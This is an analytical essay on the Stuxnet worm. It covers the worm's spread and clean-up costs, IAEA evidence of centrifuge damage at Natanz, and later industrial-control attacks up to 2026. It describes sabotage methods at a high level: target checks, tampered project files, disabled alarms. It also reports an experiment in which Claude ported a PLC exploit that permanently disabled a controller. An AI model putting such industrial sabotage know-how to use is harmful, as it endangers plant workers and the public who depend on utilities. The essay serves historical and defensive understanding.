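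Siemens had no reports from Iranian plants, so its count of zero damaged plants is weak evidence about Iran, which had the most infections and where at least one steelmaker seems to have had the worm on its network. The payload's strict target checks are a better reason to think that Iranian factories also escaped damage.

In December 2010, an official of the US Department of Homeland Security said that the worm did not appear to have affected any systems in the United States (*No apparent Stuxnet impact in US*, 2010). He must have meant that it had not disrupted any. The oil company Chevron found the worm on its network that same year but disclosed this only in 2012. Chevron told the news site CNET that it had dealt with the infection immediately and "without incident", according to Penurious Penguin in *Stuxnet Infected (But Didn't Affect) Chevron Network In 2010*. Rozenshtein (2012), in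 *Stuxnet Infected Chevron*, also reports no apparent damage.

Mark Koelmel, a Chevron manager, was more worried. In Seed Daily's *Chevron says hit by Stuxnet virus in 2010* (2012), he says he doubts that the US government even realised how far the worm had spread, and expects the downside to be "far worse than what they actually accomplished". He seems to have meant later consequences, since Chevron had reported no harm.

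The main known burden was the work of removing the worm. This was fairly simple on an ordinary office PC. On a computer with Siemens software, the worm might also have altered project files, databases and the controllers themselves. ICS-CERT's *Stuxnet Malware Mitigation (Update B)* (2010), an advisory from the American government's response team for industrial control systems, warned that the removal tool could leave some of these changes behind, and nobody yet knew whether they would cause trouble later. The team advised owners to consult Siemens on whether to clean such a computer or rebuild it.

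ICS-CERT also describes sending analysts to an infected manufacturing plant in 2010. They found the worm on every engineering computer and on several other machines connected to the control network. Any engineer there who loaded a program into a controller had therefore been using an infected computer. The analysts and the owner had to work out a removal process in several stages for that particular network, and the analysts left only after confirming that the worm was gone. The summary mentions no damage to the plant's machinery.

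Some bystanders may also have lost working time before anyone knew what was wrong. The crashes at VirusBlokAda's customer and the errors at Behrooz's company disrupted ordinary work, whether or not those organisations had any connection to Natanz. In MEED's *Stuxnet worm still active*, a Symantec executive repeats reports that Iran threw out thousands of infected computers from two plants. If the reports are true, replacing those computers may have been the largest expense, though not all computers at a nuclear site would count as collateral infections.

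No estimate of the total cost appears to have been published. Siemens and ICS-CERT counted infections and described the clean-up, but gave no figures for money or working hours. If each of the 100,000 machines took a technician one hour to clean, the total would be about 50 years of full-time work, spread over more than 155 countries. The real figure could be much lower, since antivirus programs removed many copies automatically, or higher if many plants had to rebuild their engineering computers.

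### The end date

The remaining copies stopped spreading at midnight on 24 June 2012, according to each computer's clock. *Stuxnet Includes Expiration Date to Halt Spread of Malware* (Lemos, 2012) quotes Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky, who took the date to be "the end date of the mission".

The worm's end date, in June 2012, passed almost unnoticed outside Iran. Mitchell's *Stuxnet Cyberweapon Operation Comes to Halt* reports that the worm had by then infected about 130,000 computers, roughly two-thirds of them in Iran. If that total is comparable with Symantec's, the worm infected 100,000 machines in its first 15 months and only 30,000 in the next 21. The Weekly Standard's *Stuxnet Deactivates Itself, Iranians Crow* (2012), citing the Christian Science Monitor, reports that all but a few hundred of the infected computers were already in quarantine.

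## What Stuxnet did to enrichment at Natanz

The evidence that Stuxnet damaged centrifuges comes from inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who regularly counted the machines in the centrifuge hall, and from a few remarks by Iranian officials. No outside expert has reported examining a centrifuge that the worm broke. Langner cautions that nobody knows how many controllers it infected, and that the problems inspectors recorded in 2009 could in theory have had a different cause.

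### The inspectors' counts

In 2009, Iran had centrifuges in three of the hall's eight planned modules. A24 was the oldest and ran fairly well. Iran had begun filling A26 by early 2008 and was still installing machines in A28. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), a quarterly report, lists 8,692 installed centrifuges on 2 November. Only 3,936 of them, in 24 cascades, were enriching uranium. Another 12 cascades, all in A26, were under vacuum, which usually means the centrifuges were spinning without gas in them. The machines in A28 had not started yet.

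The IAEA reported in February 2010 that, by 31 January, Iran had disconnected some centrifuges in 11 of A26's 18 cascades. The table below shows the module before and after this. Most of the counts are IAEA figures that Albright and colleagues tabulated. The August 2010 counts come directly from the IAEA (2010), because Albright and colleagues' row for A26 adds up to more cascades than the module had. In *The Pleasures of Self-Deception*, Jones (2011) calculated the output figures from the same IAEA reports.

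| Date of count | Cascades enriching, whole plant | A26: enriching | A26: under vacuum | A26: out of service | Output in the preceding months (kg of uranium a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2009 | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 53 |
| 12 August 2009 | 28 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 57 |
| 2 November 2009 | 24 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 57 |
| 31 January 2010 | 23 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 78 |
| 24 May 2010 | 24 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 81 |
| 28 August 2010 | 23 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 80 |
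| 5 November 2010 | 29 | no figure | no figure | no figure | 91 |

In December 2010, Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran had decommissioned and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and inferred that these machines had broken. They relied mainly on the disconnected cascades and gave no itemised count. The 11 disconnected cascades had room for 1,804 centrifuges, so if all the losses were in those cascades, more than half their machines failed. That doesn't fit Langner's early guess that the broken machines had all belonged to six cascades under one controller.

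Warrick (2011), in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack*, reported that the inspectors' cameras had recorded workers hauling away many crates of broken equipment. Iran dismantled more than 10 per cent of the plant's centrifuges in six months between late 2009 and the spring of 2010. This agrees with the estimate of 1,000, though both figures ultimately depend on information from the IAEA.

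The number of installed centrifuges fell by only 82 between November and January, to 8,610, so it did not reflect the losses. That total equals 52 and a half cascades, which means the inspectors must have counted all 18 cascades of A26 as complete, including the 11 with disconnected machines. The drop of 82 came from A28, where Iran had emptied one cascade and was emptying a second. The centrifuges there had never run, so they were not removed because an attack on their speed had broken them. Iran may have wanted them as replacements for A26.

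Iranian officials played down the damage and contradicted each other. On 23 November 2010, Ali Akbar Salehi, head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago" but that Iran had stopped it before it harmed any equipment. Within a week, President Ahmadinejad admitted attackers had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". He blamed software in electronic parts and did not name Stuxnet.

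### Comparison with ordinary breakage

The figure of 1,000 means little without a baseline. Officials had put ordinary failures at up to 10 per cent a year. If that rate applied to all the centrifuges installed in November 2009, then

ordinary losses per quarter = 8,692 · 0.10 / 4 ≈ 217

If all 1,000 centrifuges failed in the three months between the November and January counts, Iran lost 4.6 times as many as usual. If they failed over the six months that Warrick describes, Iran lost 2.3 times the usual 435.

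The baseline is probably too high, because the machines in A28 were standing still and could hardly break. Only the 5,904 centrifuges in A24 and A26 were running, and losing 10 per cent of those a year means losing about 148 a quarter. A loss of 1,000 in one quarter is almost seven times that.

Ordinary failures would account for roughly 150 to 435 of the 1,000 centrifuges, depending on the period and the baseline. That leaves about 565 to 850 unexplained. It is therefore misleading to say that Stuxnet destroyed 1,000 centrifuges, even if it caused all the unusual breakage.

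If centrifuges failed independently, chance would not plausibly explain the excess, because a plant that averaged 217 failures a quarter would rarely have more than 250. But a crashing rotor can wreck its neighbours, so failures tend to come in clusters. The officials' 10 per cent was also a rough figure for the whole plant, and A26 may always have had a higher failure rate.

### Other possible causes

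Albright and colleagues considered whether Iran had built or assembled the centrifuges in A26 badly. They thought it would be unusual, though not impossible, for the second module to be worse than the first, and a bad batch would not explain why the machines took so long to fail.

They also considered a variant of this explanation, in which A26 was the first module that Iran filled with parts it had made itself. The better machines in A24 would then have come from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. But Pakistan and Iran had acknowledged the transfer of only 500 centrifuges, and A24 held almost 3,000. There was no evidence that the network had delivered up to 2,500 more.

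Another possibility was sabotage that didn't involve a worm. A foreign intelligence service had reportedly tampered with frequency converters that Iran bought in Turkey and used at the smaller pilot plant at Natanz, though the damage there was limited. Ahmadinejad's remark about electronic parts fits that operation as well as it fits Stuxnet.

The timing only partly supports Stuxnet as the cause. Two cascades in A26 stopped enriching between the start of June and 12 August 2009. The worm was released on 23 June and waited almost 13 days on a controller before attacking, so the first speed attack could not have begun before 6 July. The worm could have stopped those two cascades only if it entered Natanz within a few weeks of its release. The older pressure attack might have stopped them instead, or A26 might already have had other problems. The much larger breakdown between November and January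 fits the worm better, and Salehi's "one year and several months" also points to the summer of 2009.

The lack of such damage in A24 is harder to explain. Albright and colleagues suggest A24 may have used other controllers, or too few of the converters the code looked for. Iran may also have replaced broken machines fastest in the cascades that were enriching, which would have hidden the losses there.

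Stuxnet remains the most likely cause of much of the excess. The attackers wrote it to break this type of centrifuge in this plant, and many broke there a few months after they released it. Albright and colleagues were more guarded. They called it "a reasonable explanation" but said questions remained about it.

The attackers built the widespread version of Stuxnet in March 2010, a month after inspectors had found the 11 damaged cascades. If Stuxnet caused that damage, it must have done so through earlier versions, which spread far less. The number of cascades enriching uranium then stayed at 23 or 24 until late August, so inspectors could see no second loss of similar size as the worm spread more widely. The later versions may still have done harm. In a February 2011 update quoted in TradeArabia, Albright's institute noted that Iran had shut down many centrifuges for months, which probably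 limited further damage.

A later halt in enrichment, in November 2010, might have been caused by a second attack. The IAEA's report of that month states that no cascade was enriching on 16 November. Six days later, Iran told the agency that 28 cascades were running again. Albright and colleagues write that the halt followed widespread fluctuations in the centrifuges' operation. They could not tell whether Stuxnet had caused more damage or Iran had stopped the plant to remove the worm.

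The inspectors' counts could also have missed much of the damage. Albright's institute argues in *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) that the pressure attack could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. In that case, the additional breakages would have looked like Iran's usual ones. The estimate of 1,000 covers only the period when losses were too large to overlook, and it leaves out any damage the first version did from 2007 onwards.

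### Enriched uranium

The damage did not reduce the plant's output of low-enriched uranium, which contains about 3.5 per cent uranium-235. Output held steady at around 55 kilograms a month in 2009 and rose to about 80 at the start of 2010, while Iran was removing broken machines. Diplomats with access to the inspectors' findings described a hurried effort to keep production up. One of them, quoted in Hot Air's *Stuxnet did minimal damage to Iran's key nuclear facility* (2011), said the Iranians "have been able to quickly replace broken machines".

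Fewer cascades were producing more uranium, so each centrifuge must have been doing more enrichment work. Jones calculates that annual output per centrifuge rose by about 75 per cent, from 0.5 to 0.87 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. He doesn't explain how Iran achieved this. Part of the gain may have come from keeping the best cascades in service and shutting down the worst.

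Iran also had centrifuges to spare for enriching uranium to a higher level. On 9 February 2010, nine days after inspectors recorded the disconnected cascades, it began enriching to nearly 20 per cent in a cascade at the pilot plant.

Albright and colleagues noted that between February and August 2010, the plant used more uranium hexafluoride per kilogram of product than in the previous three months, which could mean that the centrifuges were enriching less efficiently. But the IAEA's figures for a longer period show that those three months were unusually good, and that the plant still used less gas per kilogram in the spring and summer than it had the year before. It used a little over 11 kilograms of gas per kilogram of product in the year to October 2009, 9.8 in the winter that followed, and 10.4 from February to mid-October 2010.

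The last output figure in the table, 91 kilograms a month, may be too high. In the same November, Albright, Stricker and Walrond wrote in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (2010) that production might have decreased. Jones notes that Iran's running estimates proved slightly too low when inspectors measured the stock in November 2009, and he left that correction out of his rates. But inspectors measured the stock again in October 2010, in the middle of his last interval, so the 91 figure may include a similar correction. Iran's own estimate for the final two weeks of October works out at only 71 kilograms a month. Two weeks is too short to establish a trend, and even that rate is well above those of 2009.

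### How much time Iran lost

Most of the disagreement about how much Stuxnet delayed enrichment at Natanz comes from different assumptions about what would have happened without it.

In 2010, American officials said that because of technical problems at Natanz, Iran was still three to five years away from being able to produce a nuclear weapon. Israeli officials made similar statements around the end of the year. Jones argues that journalists combined these statements with the news about Stuxnet and concluded that the worm had caused a long delay. Earlier estimates had put Iran a year or less from a weapon, so he takes the officials to mean that the time needed had tripled or quintupled, which would be a delay of two to four years. *Stuxnet: The World's First Cyber... Boomerang?* repeats at second hand another claim by American officials, that the delay was eighteen months to two years. Neither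 claim came with a public calculation.

Jones estimated the loss by assuming that without the attack Iran would have kept 30 cascades running, as in May 2009, and that output depended only on the number of cascades. On those assumptions, a drop of 20 to 23 per cent for 18 months would have meant that Iran lost about four months of production. He added that even this loss had not occurred, because output had risen. In August 2010, Iran passed 1,900 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, which he considered enough for one weapon after further enrichment. In *Cyber Attack, What Cyber Attack?* (2011), Jones found that production was still steady in March 2011.

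His figure of four months is a fair rough estimate if its assumption holds. His claim that Iran lost nothing is weaker, because it compares 2010 with 2009. If Iran would have learned to get more from each centrifuge anyway, then without Stuxnet it could have applied that improvement to more cascades and produced more enriched uranium.

From February to August 2010, about 23.5 cascades produced 80 kilograms a month, or 3.4 kilograms per cascade.

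- If 30 cascades had been running at that rate, they would have produced 102 kilograms a month. Over a year, Iran would have lost about 265 kilograms, or a little more than three months of its actual output.
- If all 54 cascades that Iran had installed by November had been running, they would have produced 184 kilograms a month. The loss over a year would have been about 1,250 kilograms, or more than 15 months of actual output.

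The second case gives a high estimate of Stuxnet's effect because it assumes that Iran could have started all of A28 at the beginning of 2010 and that every additional cascade would have worked as well as the ones Iran kept in service.

In its February 2011 update, Albright's institute compared the plant's growth with what it had expected. According to an extract in Dawn, the institute said the attack had "rattled the Iranians", delayed the plant's expansion and used up part of a limited supply of replacement centrifuges. But the attack had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. The institute also concluded that centrifuges may be harder to destroy by cyberattack "than often believed", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*.

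Langner estimates that Stuxnet caused a two-year setback. He thinks the attackers meant to shorten the life of the centrifuges and make Iran's engineers doubt that they could ever get the machines and their control system to work. He accepts that Stuxnet did not destroy a substantial number of centrifuges or significantly reduce the output of enriched uranium, but he denies that the attackers were trying to do either.

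He also argues that a more violent attack would not have delayed Iran any longer. By his count, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in stock. It could mass-produce them and did not seem to be in a hurry. Pakistan had lost 4,000 centrifuges in an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb.

Iran probably had fewer usable spare centrifuges than Langner suggests. His figure of 5,000 is close to the 4,838 centrifuges that were in place at Natanz but not enriching in January 2010. If he counted those, his reserve includes the damaged cascades of A26. The institute's "limited supply" and his large stock may therefore refer to mostly the same machines.

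The code supports Langner's view of the attackers' aim, but there is less support for his estimate of a two-year delay. *To Kill a Centrifuge* contains no calculation of the figure and doesn't say how the programme would have developed without the worm. Langner contrasts Iran, which took over ten years to enrich successfully, with Pakistan, which took two. But most of Iran's difficulties came before Stuxnet, and its output per centrifuge improved sharply in the months when the attack should have been frustrating its engineers most.

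A delay of about two years looks reasonable if measured by the number of cascades enriching. Iran had 30 in May 2009 and did not exceed that number for almost 21 months, until February 2011, when the IAEA (2011) counted 31. Blaming Stuxnet for the whole pause in growth assumes that Iran would otherwise have kept adding cascades at its earlier pace and that nothing else was wrong with A26.

Two academic studies from 2013 are more sceptical. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive". She argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and may even have benefited Iran overall. Ynetnews reports that she told the Telegraph that Iran's ability to install more machines "was not hindered" and that its enrichment capacity had increased. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than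 hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she accepts that growth might have been faster without the worm but does not count this as a setback.

Barzashka and Albright's institute largely agree on the facts, but she asks whether the programme shrank, while the institute asks whether it grew as fast as expected. Her claim that the attack was a net benefit to Iran goes further than the evidence, because the later increase in capacity may have had other causes. The benefit was presumably that Iran learned to guard its plants better, which is plausible but hard to measure.

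The political scientist Lindsay, writing in the same year, accepts that Stuxnet disrupted enrichment but concludes that "at best" it produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself", as the Cato Institute quotes him. The output figures offer little support for even a temporary slow-down, unless one assumes that the rate would otherwise have risen further. Lindsay is mainly interested in a popular theory that cyberattacks favour weak states over strong ones. He thinks Stuxnet suggests the opposite, because turning code into a working weapon was so complex that it could add only marginally to the power of an already strong state.

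Langner argues against sceptics that the attack should not be judged by centrifuges or kilograms. He also thinks the attackers were satisfied, since officials would hardly have boasted to Sanger about a failure. That is weak evidence, because officials have reasons to praise a secret operation whatever it achieved. The institute defended such attacks more modestly, as an alternative to air strikes, which most experts expected to be ineffective or counterproductive. On that view, even slowing the plant's expansion was worthwhile if it made war less likely, though centrifuge counts cannot show whether it did.

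### Growth after 2010

Iran soon made up for any enrichment it lost to Stuxnet. The IAEA (2012) reported that by February 2012, 52 of the 54 installed cascades were enriching, and Iran had enlarged 30 of them from 164 to 174 centrifuges. If the working cascades were full, about 8,800 centrifuges were enriching, compared with 4,920 at the peak of 2009 and 3,772 in January 2010. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's total of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

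Israel and then the United States bombed Natanz in June 2025, more than a decade after the delay from Stuxnet had ended. In Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026), Albright said that American and Israeli strikes had severely damaged Iran's ability to build a nuclear weapon, a much stronger claim than he had ever made about Stuxnet.

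## 2011 to 2026: what later attackers took from Stuxnet

Symantec and Langner both expected more attacks on industrial equipment, but of different kinds. Symantec wrote in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that few attackers had the resources to build anything comparable, so it did not expect a wave of equally sophisticated threats. In *Safeguarding critical infrastructure from the next Stuxnet*, deSouza repeated this forecast for the company but warned that more attacks on infrastructure were likely.

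Langner agreed in 2013 that Stuxnet had needed a state behind it, above all for intelligence, for getting into the plant and for testing. He argued that the attackers must have rehearsed on a working cascade filled with uranium gas, because both attacks affect empty centrifuges quite differently from full ones. But he thought imitators would choose easier targets. Power stations, substations and chemical plants buy their control systems from a handful of suppliers, often in nearly identical configurations. An engineer who knows one plant therefore knows much of the next, and attackers can use the same code on both. Shutting down many substations at once can make a grid collapse, even though losing one hardly affects it. Once somebody packaged the methods as a software tool, people with much less skill could use them.

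Langner also expected imitators to drop the restraint. He estimated that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, which attackers who want publicity don't need to pay for. He doubted that they would worry about collateral damage as much as American forces did, or consult lawyers.

Both forecasts could be right, since Symantec's was about attacks as elaborate as Stuxnet and Langner's was about simpler ones.

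### Duqu, Flame and Gauss

The first relatives of Stuxnet to be discovered were spying programs, which limited their own spread more strictly than Stuxnet had. A university laboratory in Budapest found one of them, Duqu, in 2011. Symantec concluded that Duqu's developers had access to Stuxnet's source code, the readable text from which the program was built. Duqu collected information from a small number of organisations, including some connected with industrial control systems, but had no payload for controllers. It spread to other computers on a network only when its operators ordered it to, and it deleted itself after about a month unless they extended that period.

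Flame, a spying program that Kaspersky and others described in May 2012, was much larger than Stuxnet and shared code with Stuxnet 0.5. It could spread by USB stick and over local networks, but only when an operator switched those functions on. Soon after Flame was exposed, Symantec saw its operators send some infected computers a command to erase the program. Symantec reported no similar clean-up for Stuxnet.

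Gauss, which Kaspersky found later that year, was most common in Lebanon and stole passwords, including those for Lebanese banks. It also carried an encrypted payload that Kaspersky could not read, because the key was nowhere in the program. On each computer, Gauss put the names of certain folders through a long one-way calculation and tested the result. Only a computer with the expected folder names could produce the key. Stuxnet's target checks had only decided whether its payload ran, so anyone with a copy could read it.

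This is a stricter target check, because a programming mistake can't run code that is still encrypted. The method also hides the target. Analysts recognised Natanz from disabled code left in the worm, whereas Kaspersky had to appeal to the public for help with Gauss and had little to show them. The check's weakness is that it tests folder names rather than equipment. If someone at the target had renamed the right folder, the payload would have stayed locked, and a bystander's computer with the same folders would have unlocked it.

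Programs from the same family of developers kept the limits on spread. But these programs were used for spying, and detection would have ended their access, so the developers had good reason to keep the number of copies small whether or not they cared about bystanders.

### Kyiv in 2016 and the Triton attack in 2017

The attackers who cut the power in part of Kyiv on 17 December 2016 used their own code. ESET, which named it Industroyer, and the industrial security company Dragos, which named it CrashOverride, published analyses in June 2017. The code opened circuit breakers by sending ordinary commands in four of the standard languages that grid equipment uses. The commands worked because the equipment doesn't check who sent them. In 2013, Langner had described this as the worst kind of weakness in control systems, because it is a feature rather than a bug and no supplier will fix it overnight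 with a patch.

The program was not a worm. The attackers had broken into the grid operator's network beforehand, placed the code there themselves and set it up for the equipment they found. The power was back in about an hour. Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers had also hoped to damage equipment when engineers restored the current. Part of the code tried to disable devices that protect power lines from overload, but this part didn't work.

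The use of standard languages closely fits Langner's forecast. Much of the Kyiv code would work on substations in other countries once someone entered new addresses, whereas adapting Stuxnet's payload to another enrichment plant would have meant starting again with that plant's valves and motors.

Triton, which the security company FireEye described in December 2017, targeted a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such plants have a safety system, a separate set of controllers used only to shut the process down before it becomes dangerous. Langner had predicted that later attackers would look first at protection and safety systems, and warned that the extra reliability features of these systems were never designed to withstand a cyberattack. The attackers gained remote access to the safety system's engineering computer and used it to put their own code on the controllers. The controllers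 detected an inconsistency, stopped, and brought the plant to a safe halt, which led the owner to investigate.

Triton did not copy itself either, and the known damage was lost production. FireEye thought the attackers were probably preparing to cause physical harm and had triggered the shutdown by accident. Their target was as specific as Stuxnet's, down to the model of controller, but they showed little sign of restraint. Stuxnet's attackers left the protection system alone while they changed the speed of the centrifuges. Disabling a safety system at a petrochemical plant puts the people who work there at risk.

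Langner's forecast about ready-made tools also came true. By 2021, Makrakis and colleagues were partly blaming the spread of "commodity tools and techniques" for the growing threat to infrastructure. In April 2022, American agencies warned of a toolkit that could attack controllers from several manufacturers and help less skilled people do what had previously taken experts. Dragos, which called it Pipedream, believed it had found the toolkit before anyone used it to cause damage.

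### Water utilities, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers took over controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics, including one at a booster station of the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. American agencies attribute the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to YAC News' *Iran-linked hackers target U.S. water and UK energy infrastructure* (2026), the group broke in with default passwords and left a message that every Israeli-made device was a legal target. Secureworks' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems* reports that the attackers shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line, and describes the wider campaign as global and probably opportunistic.

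The agencies counted at least 75 compromised controllers. Trend Micro says they were all in American water facilities, but YAC News, which attributes the figure to the agencies, says they were spread across the United States, Britain, Israel and Ireland. Securonix's *CyberAv3ngers Reprised* (2026) interprets the defaced screens as meant to show off the group's access, not to cause physical harm.

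Stuxnet also looked for particular makes of equipment, but only as one of several checks, while CyberAv3ngers chose its targets by make alone. In its message, the group treated the manufacturer's nationality as reason enough to attack, although the people who depended on the pump had no part in the dispute.

By 2026 the group had become more capable. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a study with Siemens on 30 November. According to YAC News's summary, the attackers worked by hand on controllers at American water utilities and British energy companies. They copied the project files, altered or deleted parts of the programs and changed the readings on operators' screens. At one American site, the FBI watched them load a malicious project with the manufacturer's own software. The project kept the instructions the equipment needed to keep running,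 but overrode the settings that held the process within safe limits and disabled alarms and automatic shutdown.

Much of this resembles the attack on Natanz, where the attackers also used project files, the supplier's engineering software and screens that looked normal. The resemblance doesn't prove that Iran learned the methods from Stuxnet, because any engineer who wanted to sabotage a controller might arrive at the same steps, and the agencies' account doesn't mention Stuxnet's code. But Iran had more reason than most countries to study the worm, and in 2013 Langner listed Iran among roughly 30 states with offensive programmes.

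The operators found many of their targets by searching for them. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) describes more than 65 rented servers, some with copies of Windows that already had ordinary engineering software installed. On one day in November 2025, nine of the group's addresses sent 4,423 probes to 16 organisations, spaced irregularly to avoid looking like a scan. The group used no zero-day and, in this campaign, no malware. Unit 42 documents no physical damage and does not name the victims or say how many there were.

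A separate wave of attacks hit American water utilities that summer. LevelBlue (2026) reports that utilities in at least seven states had found incidents by 30 July and that some attacks had degraded their operations. By 10 August, at least 12 states were affected, according to Cyware's *Coordinated Attacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026). In early August, investigators had not yet said who was responsible. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026) notes that the attacks closely coincided with a rise in Iranian activity, which suggests a link but does not establish one.

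| Attack | Did it copy itself? | How the attackers chose the target | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv, 2016 | no | broke into the grid operator and set the code up for its equipment | power cut of about an hour |
| Triton, 2017 | no | broke into one plant and attacked its model of safety controller | shutdown of the plant |
| Unitronics controllers, 2023 | no | Israeli make, default passwords | defaced screens, one pump stopped |
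| CyberAv3ngers, 2025 to 2026 | no | searched for controllers reachable from the internet | weakened alarms, operators unable to see or steer processes |
| US water utilities, summer 2026 | no sign of it | controllers reachable from the internet | degraded operations at some utilities |

### Why the saboteurs stopped using worms

People directed all of these intrusions, although in Kyiv they left the last step to a program. They probably worked this way mainly because access was easier. Stuxnet had to copy itself because nobody outside Natanz could connect to the controllers there. Anyone on the internet could connect to the water utilities' controllers, so an attacker would have gained nothing by infecting 100,000 other computers first. Cyware found that these controllers don't require authentication and that most of the exposed devices were on mobile phone networks, which a utility's own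 IT staff may not monitor.

This explains Kyiv and Triton less well, because those attackers had to work their way in through other computers. But a patient attacker could reach both networks from outside, and someone already inside can study the plant, try something, and change the plan. The designers of a worm for an air-gapped plant have to foresee everything, which is why Stuxnet 0.5 required so many conditions to be met before it closed a valve.

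Stuxnet's spread exposed the operation, which may also have discouraged later attackers from using worms. Symantec could trace the operation only because it had so many copies of the worm and their logs. An intruder who works by hand with the supplier's own software leaves no malware for antivirus companies to collect. ThreatRoundup's advice on finding CyberAv3ngers therefore focuses on the group's servers and on unexplained changes to controllers. But fear of exposure can't be the only reason, since the same group had put its name on its victims' screens in 2023.

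The record is also biased because it contains only attacks that someone noticed, and fast16 went unexplained for two decades. A worm that stayed inside one organisation and did subtle damage could be running now, undetected. Destructive worms did not disappear after Stuxnet, but NotPetya, which spread in 2017, destroyed data on ordinary computers and had no code for machinery. For physical sabotage, the known cases support only the narrower conclusion that attackers have preferred to work by hand wherever they could get a connection.

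Attackers who did without a worm avoided collateral infections, but their code also lacked the target check that restrained Stuxnet's payload. The harm therefore depends on what the operator is willing to do, and the operators of 2026 were willing to switch off alarms at a water utility. Predatory Sparrow, which claimed an attack on an Iranian steelworks in June 2022, published footage of molten metal spilling across the floor and said it had taken care to protect innocent people. Only the group's own word and the video support its claim of caution.

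### The reconstruction of September 2026

In February 2011, activists published code for parts of Stuxnet that the Anonymous collective had taken from the American security company HBGary. Softpedia (2011) explains that this was decompiled code, meaning a program had translated the finished worm back into something resembling source code. Such translations usually lack the original names and comments and are hard to read. Michael Gregg, a security executive quoted in The Hacker News' *Anonymous hackers release Stuxnet worm* (2011), still saw "real potential that others will build on what is being released". Investigators have not reported finding that code in any of the attacks in the table.

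In September 2026, an unknown researcher published a much fuller reconstruction, about 15,000 lines long, with instructions for building it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code, publishes it on Github*, the code needs Windows XP or Windows 7, and seeing the payload work also requires the right Siemens software and ideally the hardware. An early reader pointed out an error that could crash Windows. It isn't clear whether the error is new or comes from the original, which also crashed computers in Iran.

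AI's role is uncertain. Amir (2026), in *How the mighty have fallen*, suggests a mixture of public decompiled code and AI, but only as a question. Using AI to reverse engineer software would have been ordinary by then. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* describes AI reverse engineering old games, Photoshop and banking software at record speed. In November, Zorz (2026), in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, reported that the security company Intezer had used AI to rebuild source code for several compiled programs, including a backdoor belonging to the espionage group Turla.

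The rebuilt worm is badly out of date as a weapon. Microsoft patched the shortcut and print-service flaws in 2010, and antivirus programs recognise Stuxnet. An attacker could remove the end date, but the payload would still be written for one plant's equipment.

However, a patch protects only the computers on which it is installed. Security Affairs cites Kaspersky's finding that attackers were still exploiting the shortcut flaw between November 2013 and June 2014, more than three years after the patch. Industrial plants replace equipment slowly, so they probably still have some of the old Windows computers for which the reconstruction was built.

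The methods used on the controllers have stayed usable for longer than the Windows exploits. Langner writes that Siemens took two years to patch one of the weaknesses in its engineering software, and that in 2013 no patch yet stopped an attacker from replacing the library file or feeding a controller's program false sensor readings. But he and Symantec had already described those methods in detail. WTOP's *a landmark cyberattack is still a cautionary tale* (2026) called Stuxnet a blueprint for bad actors two months before the reconstruction appeared. The new code saves an imitator some work but adds little knowledge.

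AI may matter more for new attacks than for reviving Stuxnet. On 20 August 2026, American agencies warned that hackers were using AI-assisted tools against Siemens controllers (Betz, 2026, *US warns of active cyber threat targeting critical infrastructure*). Siemens said in the autumn that it had found no previously unknown flaws in its industrial control products and no rise in attacks, so the tools were probably making known methods quicker to use.

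*Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the security company Forescout had Anthropic's Claude adapt an existing exploit from one model of WAGO controller to another. The work took hours, cost a few hundred dollars, and ended with the controller permanently disabled. This weakens Symantec's argument from cost, at least for attackers who only want to disable a controller. Stuxnet's makers needed the controllers to keep working for months while the centrifuges broke, so they had to know the plant and test the code on real machines.

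## Stuxnet compared with worms that attacked any machine

Later saboteurs mostly did not use worms, so the best comparisons for Stuxnet's spread are with worms built for other purposes. Six of the best known are Morris, Code Red, Slammer, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya. None had a condition like Stuxnet's limiting where the payload could act.

### Seven worms side by side

The Morris worm, which a student released in November 1988, was the first to spread over a network without help from users. According to the US General Accounting Office, it destroyed no files, but its copies slowed the machines they ran on. Most sites had removed it within two days.

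In July 2001, the Code Red worm put the words "Hacked by Chinese" on some websites, according to CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic. Its makers also programmed infected machines to flood the White House website. Nextgov's *White House foils computer worm* (2001) reports that the White House moved the site to the next numerical address.

Slammer, from January 2003, had no payload and did harm only by clogging networks.

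Conficker appeared in 2008 and gave its operators remote control of many Windows PCs. Estimates ranged from 200,000 to over 10 million, according to ITPro's *Conficker cost may hit £6.2 billion*. Bekker (2019) writes in *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* that the operators used the PCs only for a scareware campaign, which frightens people into buying useless security software, and earned little from it.

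WannaCry encrypted people's files in May 2017 and demanded a ransom. A month later, NotPetya destroyed data on company networks and closed shipping ports around the world. The White House blamed the Russian military for NotPetya (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018).

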